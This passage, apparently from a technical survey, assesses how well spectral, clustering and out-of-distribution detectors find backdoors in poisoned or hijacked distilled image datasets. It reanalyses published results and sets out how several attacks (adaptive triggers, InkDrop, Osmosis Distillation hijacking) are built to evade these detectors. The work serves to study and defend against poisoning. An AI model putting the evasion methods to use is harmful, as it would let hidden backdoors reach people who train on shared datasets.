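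The proof rests on the covariance of the mixed class, which describes how much the class varies in each direction. With $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$, it is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term is the variance added by the gap between the means. Under the condition, it exceeds $3\sigma^2$ along the line joining the means, while the variation within the two groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The top singular vector therefore points mostly along that line. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, most of each group then falls on its own side of the threshold.

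The means must be farther apart when the poisoned fraction is smaller. They must be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% is. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the method may well work when the means are closer together.

The condition above describes whole distributions. The version for actual samples is stricter. It requires a poisoned fraction below one quarter, a constant of 10 instead of 6, and on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of samples. If the unstated constant in that bound were 1, a class with 64 features and 10% poisoned samples would need about 5,500 images, which is close to the size of a CIFAR-10 class but far more than the ten or fifty images in a distilled class.

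### Results on large datasets

The filter worked very well on ordinary CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues tested eight backdoors, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The filter missed at most 7 poisoned images when 500 were added, and between 0 and 57 when 250 were added. Even in the worst case, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered inputs, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. An imperfect filter can work on a large dataset because a few dozen leftover images are too few to plant the backdoor again.

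Poisoned samples leave a trace in the singular values of a class, which measure how much the class varies in each direction. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored cars to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is small compared with the ordinary differences between photographs.

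They also merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to see whether more variety among the clean images would hide the poisoned ones. The filter still removed every poisoned image from the merged class in all the reported runs. This is mildly encouraging for distilled data, whose images may also vary a lot within a class, but the merged class had thousands of samples from which to estimate a direction, far more than a distilled class usually has.

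The method is still used outside image classification. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes its use for models trained on program code, where attacks could succeed every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

An attack that keeps poisoned images close to clean ones in feature space can defeat the filter even on ordinary photographs. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. It found none in most of the class pairs tested and almost half in the pair where it did best. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have looked more typical of the class than the clean ones.

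### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures also fail when clean images vary more in one direction than poisoned images do in another. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a backdoor triggered by a single coloured pixel. The spectral filter removes the backdoor when a CIFAR-10 class contains 512 or more poisoned images. With between about 64 and 256, the filter fails, and because it discards clean images, the attack succeeds more often than it would without a filter.

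SPECTRE corrects for the ordinary variation before it looks for outliers. It first projects the feature vectors onto their $k$ most variable directions, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples alone, using a robust estimator that limits the influence of a minority of extreme points. It uses these estimates to whiten the data, shifting and rescaling all the vectors so that the clean ones have about the same variance in every direction. If the variance in some direction is still large, the poisoned samples are probably the cause.

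The robust estimate is essential because whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole class would also even out the variance that the poisoned samples add. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that all directions would then have equal variance, so the top direction would match the poisoned one only by chance.

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each vector $\tilde h_i$ a quantum entropy score. The name comes from the mathematics behind the formula, and the method runs on an ordinary computer:

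$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, both clean and poisoned, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the largest variance in any direction. When $\alpha$ is 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared distance to the centre, divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the direction of largest variance counts, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives that direction a weight of $e^4$, about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

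This compromise is useful because an attacker can spread the poisoned images over several directions. For example, the attacker can split the images into groups, put the pixel in a different position in each group, and add all the pixels to an input when using the backdoor. The table gives the number of poisoned images left in a CIFAR-10 class after Hayase and colleagues removed the images with the highest scores. All three scores use whitened features.

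| Groups of poisoned images | Poisoned images at the start | Left by distance to the centre | Left by quantum entropy score | Left by top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

SPECTRE completely removed the single-pixel backdoor at every size tested, from 16 to 1,024 poisoned images. The class had 5,000 photographs, but even that is few for a robust covariance estimate, which needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples in $d$ dimensions. The features had 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE reduces them first. A distilled class of ten images offers very little to estimate a covariance from, because ten centred vectors span at most nine dimensions. SPECTRE also needs the poisoned fraction as an input and a separate step to identify the target class.

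### The DoorPing tests

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested spectral signatures and SPECTRE on sets poisoned with DoorPing, using the same 16 combinations of distillation method, network and dataset as in their attack experiments.

Liu and colleagues compared the mean spectral signature score of the backdoored samples with that of the clean ones. The backdoored mean should be higher, but it was lower in 11 of the 16 settings. They conclude that spectral signatures cannot detect DoorPing.

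The conclusion is probably right, but the means are weak evidence for it. If backdoored and clean scores did not differ, the backdoored mean would still be lower by chance in at least 11 of 16 independent settings about one time in ten. A lower mean also does not imply that detection is impossible. If backdoored samples always scored lower, a defender could remove the samples with the lowest scores instead of the highest. The backdoored mean was lower in seven of eight settings with the 2018 distillation method, but in only four of eight with gradient matching.

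On SVHN with gradient matching, the mean score was 4.2 for backdoored samples and 15.9 for clean samples with AlexNet, but 23.0 and 10.8 with ConvNet. The direction of the difference can change with the network, so a user cannot know which end of the ranking to remove. Means of squared numbers also depend heavily on one or two extreme samples. An AUROC for each setting would have shown how well the scores ranked the images.

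Liu and colleagues report that SPECTRE's accuracy ranged from 20% on STL-10 to 100% on SVHN and was 50% or lower in half the settings. They call the method unreliable.

These percentages come from a test on a target class that they assembled from equal numbers of backdoored and clean distilled images, so that SPECTRE would have both kinds to separate. As they describe it, DoorPing affects every distilled image in the target class and none in the other classes, so no class in the actual poisoned set contains both.

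All 16 results are multiples of 10%, which fits a test with ten poisoned and ten clean images in which SPECTRE flagged ten in total. If so, choosing ten images at random would give 50% on average, and between 30% and 70% in about 98% of attempts. Eleven of the 16 results fall in that range. The exceptions, all from the 2018 method, are 100% twice on SVHN, 90% on Fashion-MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on STL-10. SPECTRE may have done no better than guessing with gradient matching, where every result lies between 40% and 70%.

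The scores on SVHN are too high to be due to chance, but they do not show that SPECTRE would find a backdoor in a real distilled set. The clean images presumably came from a separate distillation run, and two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to a trigger. Liu and colleagues do not report a control that mixes images from two clean runs, which would have shown how much of the separation was due to the backdoor.

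The equal mix also removes the majority that a robust estimator relies on. With half of the samples poisoned, the estimator could treat either group as normal, and it may fit whichever is more tightly packed. That could explain why the same method reached 100% on one dataset and 20% on another, where it mostly flagged clean images.

A user who received the actual DoorPing set would not have the clean half of the mix or know the target class. If the payload had shifted all ten target images in the same way, the last case in the example would apply to both detectors. The shift is unlikely to be perfectly uniform, but the remaining differences between the images may not reveal which class is poisoned.

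### Spectral filtering against relax-trigger

Chung and colleagues ran a more practical test, also in 2023. They applied the spectral filter to sets poisoned with relax-trigger, their partly transparent overlay, then trained a ResNet on the remaining images and measured its behaviour. This test does not require deciding which distilled images count as poisoned.

| Distilled set | Clean accuracy without filter | Clean accuracy with filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
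|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 26.3% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 34.0% | 32.5% | 90.9% | 29.0% |
| GTSRB, 430 images | 37.5% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 25.1% |
| GTSRB, 2,150 images | 75.4% | 40.0% | 65.3% | 26.0% |

Chung and colleagues judge the filter ineffective, either because it lowers clean accuracy too much or because the attack still succeeds too often. That judgment is fair for GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, where the filter cut the model's accuracy by about half or more.

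Their judgement is too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the filter clearly weakened the attack. With 500 images, it cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds, to 29%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. That rate is still far too high for a user who needs the backdoor gone. With 100 images, the filter brought the success rate below the 10% expected from guessing and lowered clean accuracy by about five points. But the attack was already weak on this smaller set, because ResNet learned neither the ordinary task nor the backdoor well from it.

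The results don't show whether the filter found the images that carried the payload. Removing any images from a small set can weaken both a backdoor and performance on the ordinary task, and the losses on GTSRB suggest that the filter removed a lot of useful data. Chung and colleagues report no comparison with removing the same number of images at random. The CIFAR-10 set with 500 images is the best sign that the filter did more than random removal would, because attack success fell so much and ordinary accuracy so little. A few of those images may have carried most of the payload.

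Results were less stable for simple-trigger, whose largest version turns every triggered input into the same white image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded fully without a filter. With the filter, it succeeded fully in two of three runs for the set of 100 images and in one of three for the set of 500, and failed completely in the others. Because the triggered inputs are identical, the model gives them all the same label, and retraining on slightly different data can flip the success rate from 100% to 0%. Three runs are therefore too few to attribute the change to the filter.

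### Faint triggers and hijacking

The attacks published in 2026 should be harder for these detectors to catch. In *InkDrop*, Yang and colleagues try to make the poisoned distilled set statistically indistinguishable from a clean one, because anomaly checks are easy to run on so few images. They train the trigger generator with a contrastive loss that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class, which shrinks the gap $\delta$ before distillation starts. The payload may also reach every distilled image of the target class. A narrow gap and a high poisoned fraction both make the spectral score less effective.

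A label-based neighbour check might do slightly better against InkDrop and SneakDoor if some target-class images have source-class neighbours. But models already confuse the two classes, so some clean images would have such neighbours too.

Neither 2023 study covered hijacking, but outlier scores may work better against it before distillation than after. In an ordinary training set, the Camouflager's samples can be a minority within a class, with features close to those of another task. This resembles the case spectral signatures were designed for, provided that the user's network separates the two kinds of features as clearly as the attacker's did. After distillation, every image may combine both tasks, in which case comparing images within a class is unlikely to reveal the second task.

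## Clustering and mixture tests in feature space

Outlier scores rank the samples within a class, but the ranking fails once about half the class is poisoned. Clustering detectors instead test whether the class contains two groups. They can in principle find a large poisoned group as easily as a small one, but the user still has to work out which group is poisoned.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a backdoored network can reach one answer for two different reasons. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The network recognises real speed-limit signs by their own features, but it recognises the poisoned ones by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The two groups should therefore look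 different in the network's last hidden layer, even though they share a label. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect set and record the output of its last hidden layer for every sample.
2. For each class, reduce these vectors to fewer dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
3. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that samples lie close to the nearer one.
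4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for a clean class too. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide.

Comparing cluster sizes takes the least computation of these methods. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put poisoned samples in a different cluster from clean ones more than 99% of the time, while clean classes split into roughly equal halves. A user who thinks an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class would therefore suspect any cluster smaller than that.

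The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the class. For sample $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the other cluster. Its score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

An average near 1 means the two groups are well separated, and an average near 0 means the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues prefer to set the threshold from trusted clean data, but suggest a value between 0.10 and 0.15 when none is available. If a class scores above the threshold, they treat its smaller cluster as poisoned.

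The third way, exclusionary reclassification, is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the samples left out. If it gives most of them their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If it assigns more of them to some other class than to their original one, the cluster is probably poisoned, and that other class is where the attacker took the images from. Retraining takes a lot of compute on a large dataset but little on a distilled one.

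The size and silhouette rules transfer less well to distilled sets. In the earlier example with five clean and five poisoned feature vectors on opposite sides of the origin, the silhouette score is 0.80, so the class looks clearly poisoned. The size rule classifies it as clean because the two clusters are equal in size. The five clean vectors alone form an evenly spaced row, which k-means splits into groups of two and three. The silhouette score is then 0.47, more than three times the upper threshold, although there is no second group. The score of an arbitrary split depends on the number of samples and dimensions, so a threshold chosen on large datasets may be useless for a class of ten. Neither rule works with one image per class, because a single sample can't be split into two clusters.

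Clean classes can score high in larger datasets as well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that happen to work on networks trained without poisoned data. The silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets. Activation clustering was not designed for these accidental triggers, but the high clean scores still suggest a risk of false alarms.

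Chen and colleagues also suggest averaging the images in each cluster so that a person can inspect the result. This can expose a cluster of stop signs among the speed limit signs, but it is unlikely to help with distilled images that look like coloured noise.

### SCAn

SCAn, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a statistical model of the features. It treats each feature vector as the sum of an identity, which all samples of a class share, and a variation, which differs from sample to sample. In a set of face photographs, the identity would be the person and the variation would include the pose. For sample $i$ in class $c$,

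$$h_i=\mu_c+e_i$$

SCAn assumes that the variation $e_i$ follows a normal distribution with the same covariance $S$ in every class. The published method estimates $S$ using a small trusted set of clean images, which activation clustering does not need. If the clean images are photographs and the suspect images are distilled, the estimate may not fit the suspect images.

SCAn then compares two explanations of each class. Either all its samples vary around one centre $m$, or they form two groups with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits. With normal variation and $g(i)$ as the group of sample $i$, it is

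$$J=2\log\frac{L_{\text{two groups}}}{L_{\text{one group}}}=\sum_i\Big[(h_i-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(h_i-m)-(h_i-m_{g(i)})^{\top}S^{-1}(h_i-m_{g(i)})\Big]$$

Each term is a squared distance in units of ordinary within-class variation, so a gap counts for more in a direction where images of the same class differ little. Splitting any class in two improves the fit, so $J$ is positive even for clean data. SCAn therefore rescales $J$ against the other classes' values and flags a class if the rescaled score $J^*$ exceeds $e^2$, about 7.389.

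Let $n$ be the number of samples in the class, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned fraction and $\Delta$ the gap between the group means. If the split matches the true groups, the sum simplifies to

$$J=n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^{\top}S^{-1}\Delta$$

The signal SCAn detects is largest when half of the class is poisoned, which is where spectral signatures stop working. It falls to zero when every sample is poisoned, because a payload that shifts the whole class equally becomes part of the class identity $\mu_c$ and leaves no second group to find.

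### Attacks that break the separation

Both detectors rely on the latent separability assumption, a term used by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Under this assumption, the clean and poisoned samples of the target class form separate clusters in the feature space of a backdoored network, while every other class forms a single cluster. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE also depend on it.

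Qi and colleagues give two reasons why the assumption often holds: the network responds strongly to the trigger, which is what spectral signatures look for, and it may learn the trigger as a shortcut separate from the features it uses for the ordinary task. A subtle trigger can weaken the separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10, where clean and poisoned features do not separate well.

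Qi and colleagues designed two attacks to remove the separation between poisoned and clean images. Some of the triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image to predict the label. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which keeps the poisoned images from forming a single cluster. Adaptive-Blend uses a transparent overlay as the trigger, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches.

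The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs. About 3% of the target class was poisoned.

| Detector | Six earlier attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

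After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded on at least 62% of triggered inputs and Adaptive-Patch on at least 93%.

Activation clustering was unreliable even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Over three runs, it removed every poisoned image for one of the six earlier attacks, none for two, and an average of about a third for the other three. That average probably means that it worked in one run and failed in the other two. SCAn did better. It removed all the poisoned images from an attack by Tang and colleagues in which the trigger works only on images from one class, while activation clustering removed a third of them.

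The adaptive attacks become easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grows towards 1,000, because the network then learns a strong response to the trigger anyway. Evading detection also lowers their success rate. Without any correctly labelled triggered images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 89% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisoned images. With equal numbers of correctly labelled and mislabelled triggered images, the success rate fell to 77% and SPECTRE removed only 7%.

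Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks make poisoned and clean samples overlap in feature space, but they need a low poisoned fraction. In a distilled set, the payload may reach every image of a class, leaving only one group. A distilled set can therefore defeat a clustering detector even if the attack was not designed to evade detection.

Confusion training, a reply from some of the same researchers, does not rely on separation. It trains a network on the suspect data together with trusted images that carry random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning ordinary image content, so any suspect samples that it still fits probably contain a trigger. The two 2023 studies that tested detectors on distilled sets, by Liu and colleagues and by Chung and colleagues, did not include this method. It is not obvious that confusion training could separate the class content from the trigger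 in a distilled image that combines both.

Clustering is still useful on ordinary data. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge filters based on activations or spectral scores effective against many attacks with mislabelled images and visible patches. They report that older data-cleaning tools struggle with triggers that change from image to image. SneakDoor and InkDrop use this kind of trigger.

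### Results on distilled sets

In 2023, Liu and colleagues also ran SCAn in their 16 DoorPing settings. The $J^*$ values they report for the target class never exceeded the detection threshold of 7.389, so SCAn missed the backdoor every time. At least 11 of the 16 values were below 2.

The highest value was 7.075, on Fashion-MNIST with ConvNet and gradient matching. The same network and method gave 3.424 on STL-10 and 2.879 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.226 on SVHN. The trigger may be stronger in some target images than in others, which would create a weak second group. Chance is also a reasonable explanation with so few images per class.

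A lower threshold could catch the value of 7.075, but whether it would be useful depends on the scores of the other nine classes, which Liu and colleagues do not report. If those scores were all near 1, a user would have good reason to suspect the target class, but if several were around 6, a lower threshold would mostly produce false alarms.

SCAn's failure here is expected from its formula, since DoorPing leaves no clean group in the target class. Liu and colleagues describe adding clean images for SPECTRE but not for SCAn, so the SCAn test is the more realistic of the two.

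In 2023, Chung and colleagues ran the same filter-and-retrain test on both clustering detectors as on the spectral filter. The table shows the results for relax-trigger, averaged over three runs.

| Distilled set | Attack success, no filter | Activation clustering | SCAn | Clean accuracy, no filter | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 42.1% | 44.6% | 55.6% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 27.2% |
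| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 90.9% | 58.2% | 82.6% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| GTSRB, 430 images | 69.1% | 28.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 23.9% | 36.9% |
| GTSRB, 2,150 images | 65.3% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 82.5% |

SCAn did little against this attack. The attack's success rate rose in two cases, fell in the other two and never went below 50%. Clean accuracy hardly fell in any of the four, so SCAn probably removed few images, whether useful or harmful.

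Activation clustering had a larger but unreliable effect. On the larger CIFAR-10 set, attack success averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so the filter must have removed much of the backdoor in some runs and little in others. On the smaller GTSRB set, it cut attack success by more than half but also reduced the model's clean accuracy by over a third.

SCAn did better against simple-trigger in some settings. Results for the 16×16 square, which covers a quarter of the image, are more informative than those for the full-size one, which were all-or-nothing. On CIFAR-10 with 500 images, SCAn cut the attack's success from 86% to 44% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. On GTSRB with 430 images, it cut success from 84% to 11% and lowered clean accuracy by five points. On the larger GTSRB set, success fell only from 70% to 61%.

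A large fall in attack success with little loss of accuracy suggests that a plain square trigger sometimes appears in only part of the distilled set, where a clustering detector can find it. Without a comparison with random removal, this remains a guess. Feature quality is another problem, because clustering can reveal only what the ResNet has learned, and the ResNet learned little from the smaller CIFAR-10 set.

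### The feature plot in *Osmosis Distillation*

The evidence on whether hijacked distilled sets separate from benign ones is entirely visual. Shi and colleagues used t-SNE to plot a benign distilled set and a hijacked one in two dimensions, based on feature vectors from the next-to-last layer of the victim's model. They did this for a CIFAR-10 set that hides MNIST and a CIFAR-100 set that hides Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. In both plots, the benign and hijacked samples were thoroughly mixed and formed no distinct clusters. Shi and colleagues take this as proof that the samples are indistinguishable at the feature level.

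A t-SNE plot cannot prove that two sets of samples do not differ consistently in their features. The method draws similar samples close together in the plane, which mostly preserves which samples are neighbours, and a consistent difference between the sets can leave those neighbours almost unchanged.

Suppose the network gives each image 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and hijacking shifts every image by 3 in one direction. Two images are typically $\sqrt{2\times512}=32$ apart if they come from the same set and $\sqrt{1024+9}\approx32.1$ apart if they come from different sets. This difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs, so the sets would look mixed in a plot. But a threshold halfway between the two sets' means along the shifted direction would assign 93% of the images to the correct set.

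Qi and colleagues found something similar in real data. Their t-SNE plots show clean and poisoned samples from the adaptive attacks mixed together. However, a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two labelled groups, still found a difference between the clean and poisoned samples in the original feature space.

Testing features from the layer just before the output may also favour the attacker. The victim's model learns to give a cat and a handwritten 3 the same label, so training may pull their features together in that layer. The two might be easier to separate in an earlier layer, or in the features of a network that was not trained on the hijacked set.

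A better test would be to train a classifier on all the features to distinguish benign from hijacked samples, then score it on samples it has not seen. Holding samples back is essential because, with 512 features, a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 images perfectly, even if the two sets were chosen at random.

In the example above, a simple classifier could assign each image to the set with the nearer average. It would classify about 91% of new images correctly if trained on 400 images from each set, but only about 65% if trained on eight from each. Shi and colleagues' main experiments use fifty images per class, which should therefore be enough to detect a shift of this size across a ten-class set. A single class of ten images would not be enough.

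The result also needs a margin of error. With 100 held-out images from each set, a classifier that has learned nothing would get an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 in about 95% of tests.

The test also needs a comparison between benign runs, a control that the SPECTRE test on DoorPing lacked. An experimenter should make several benign and several hijacked sets from the same original data, and hold back whole sets instead of individual images. If the same kind of classifier can tell two benign runs apart as well as it can tell benign from hijacked ones, it has learned differences between runs rather than signs of hijacking.

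An AUROC near 0.5 would support Shi and colleagues' claim, though only for that classifier and those features. A high AUROC would refute it, but would not by itself give users a working detector, because they would have no hijacked examples to train one on.

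## Out-of-distribution detectors and energy scores

When a payload shifts every sample of a class by the same amount, the shift can't be found by comparing those samples with each other, but it can be found by comparing them with trusted data, which the attacker hasn't altered. Out-of-distribution detectors make this kind of comparison by scoring how far an input lies from a model's training data. They normally stop a deployed classifier from answering when an input belongs to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a house number sent to a model that classifies animals. A user could apply the same scores to a distilled set before training on it.

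### Scores from the model's outputs

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $f_k(x)$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_j\exp f_j(x)}$$

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, and treats an input as unfamiliar if it falls below a threshold. The weakness is overconfidence. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, networks often give high probabilities to inputs they should not recognise, and this led researchers to the energy score:

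$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k\exp\!\big(f_k(x)/T\big)$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. A low energy means a familiar input. For the confident logits (8, 1, 0), the exponentials sum to 2,981.0 + 2.7 + 1 = 2,984.7, whose natural logarithm is 8.00, so the energy is −8.00. For the flat logits (2, 1.5, 1), they sum to 7.39 + 4.48 + 2.72 = 14.59, so the energy is −2.68.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
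|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.506 | −2.68 |
| (2, −5, −6) | 0.999 | −2.00 |
| (8, 7.5, 7) | 0.506 | −8.68 |

Both scores rate the first input as more familiar than the second. The last two rows subtract 6 from the confident logits and add 6 to the flat ones. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each energy by 6, so the input with flat logits (8, 7.5, 7) now has the lowest energy. Energy measures how strongly the network responds overall, and it can respond strongly without favouring one class.

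With $T=1$, the two scores are related by

$$\log\max_k p_k(x)=\max_k f_k(x)+E(x)$$

Softmax discards the size of the largest logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates the difference between softmax and energy scores with a house number from SVHN that a network had not been trained to recognise. The softmax scores for the house number and a familiar image were close, at 0.99 and 1.0, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19, respectively.

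Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the usual classification loss pushes down the energy of the training data. This is only a tendency because the loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 6 to every logit would change the energy but not the loss. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes fine-tuning the network on examples of unfamiliar data to widen the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but someone checking a distilled set rarely has poisoned examples to use for this.

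### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance compares a sample's feature vector $h$ with the class means $\mu_c$ of trusted data, measured in units of ordinary variation:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the trusted classes. Suppose trusted images have a standard deviation of 10 along one feature and 1 along another. A sample 10 units from the mean along the first feature scores 1, while a sample 3 units away along the second scores 9.

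Estimating the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ takes a lot of reference data. With 512 features and 300 trusted photographs in ten classes, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the user has to reduce the number of features or stabilise the estimate.

Deep nearest neighbours doesn't need a covariance estimate. It scores a sample by the distance from the sample's feature vector to the $k$-th closest reference vector. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the references have to cover the ordinary variety of images, or unusual clean samples will appear out-of-distribution.

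In their standard form, none of these scores uses the sample's label. If a photograph of a car has a small trigger and the label "cat", a model trained on clean data may still give it confident "car" logits, and it will then look normal on all four scores. So may a patch-based distilled image whose payload is in its soft label. A partial remedy is to measure the distance only to references that share the sample's label, or to use the probability of that label instead of the largest probability.

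### Clean distilled samples as false alarms

Distillation may move samples away from real photographs in feature space. Let $\mu$ be the mean feature vector of trusted photographs in a class, $q$ the average shift caused by distillation and $s$ the further shift caused by the payload. Clean distilled samples then centre on $\mu+q$ and poisoned ones on $\mu+q+s$. If $q$ has length 10 and $s$ has length 3 at a right angle to it, the clean centre lies 10 units from $\mu$ and the poisoned centre lies $\sqrt{109}\approx10.4$ units away. A threshold that rejects the poisoned centre would probably reject the clean one too. If distances were measured from the centre of clean distilled samples made by the same method, they would be 0 for the clean centre and 3 for the poisoned one.

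No published work appears to measure how many clean distilled samples these detectors reject. $q$ probably depends on how the maker produced the images. Gradient, trajectory and distribution matching do not directly optimise for images that a network trained on photographs would recognise with confidence. The resulting images could therefore produce flat logits and unusual features, and a threshold set on photographs might reject most of a clean distilled set.

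Patch-based samples should fare better. RDED keeps the patches that a trained classifier recognises most easily, which effectively selects for a high softmax score. But the finished image joins several shrunken patches with seams between them, and it may score differently from the individual patches. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with patch-based hijacking sets, clean accuracy collapsed when too many patches were joined into each image, which they attribute to the loss of coherent structure. Such an image would probably be out of distribution for a model trained on whole photographs.

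The threshold causes false alarms even if $q$ is zero. It is commonly set to accept 95% of the trusted data. If clean distilled samples scored like photographs, this threshold would flag five images in a set of 100 on average, and more than 99% of clean sets that size would contain at least one flagged image. Because a single flagged image is almost no evidence of poisoning, a user would have to judge the set by its average score or its number of flagged images.

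*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) points out that removing flagged images works only if the scores clearly separate poisoned images from clean ones. A distilled set has few clean images to lose by mistake.

One threshold for all classes can also fail badly. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives an example with SPECTRE, which scores each class on its own scale. The test removed the 2,728 highest-scoring samples from a dataset in which one class held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned samples. This caught only 23.3% of the poisoned samples, because 2,372 of the removals were from other classes. Removing the same number from the affected class alone caught 80.5%. Neighbour distances have a similar problem if some classes are more varied than others. Separate thresholds would help, but each would be set using references from only one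 class.

### Which model computes the score

A network trained on trusted photographs has not learned the payload, so its scores are free of the attacker's influence. But it may also respond very little to a small or faint trigger and give a triggered image almost the same score as a clean one. Hijacking samples give the network more to respond to, provided it can extract the features of the attacker's task.

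Training the network on the suspect set creates the opposite problem. It tends to lower the energy of every sample in the set, poisoned or clean, and a network can fit a hundred images almost perfectly. Photographs it has never trained on may well have higher energies than the suspect images. A threshold set on those photographs would then accept the whole suspect set.

A payload can even make an input look more like the training data by lowering its energy. If DoorPing's patch raises the leading logit from 8 to 12, the energy falls from −8 to about −12, and a detector that rejects only high energies scores the input as more normal than before. The user could also flag very low energies, but this would catch some ordinary images that the network recognises easily.

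Some attacks optimize directly for familiarity. InkDrop's generator pulls the features of altered images towards the target class. It also pulls the model's output probabilities for the altered images towards those for the target-class images that a stand-in model classifies most confidently. Yang and colleagues found that, on STL-10, the attack succeeded on 86.7% of triggered inputs with only the feature term in the generator's objective and on 100% after they added the output term. These rates are consistent with a test on 30 images, so the gain may be only four images. Still, looking familiar apparently didn't reduce this attack's success, whereas the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to evade clustering became somewhat less successful. Both terms act on images before distillation, and no one has measured the energies of the distilled images.

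*Osmosis Distillation* builds its synthetic images from patches that a pre-trained model assigns to the right class with high probability. This criterion is almost the same as the maximum softmax score, so the chosen patches should easily pass a detector that uses that score. Shi and colleagues then adjust the synthetic set to reproduce the training path of the hijacking samples, which could change the scores.

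No published study appears to have tested energy, Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores on poisoned distilled sets or hijacking samples. None of the four defences in the InkDrop paper uses these scores. Shi and colleagues tried an entropy test on inputs and a form of training with added noise. *Dark Distillation* leaves defences to future work.

### The anomaly test in federated hijacking

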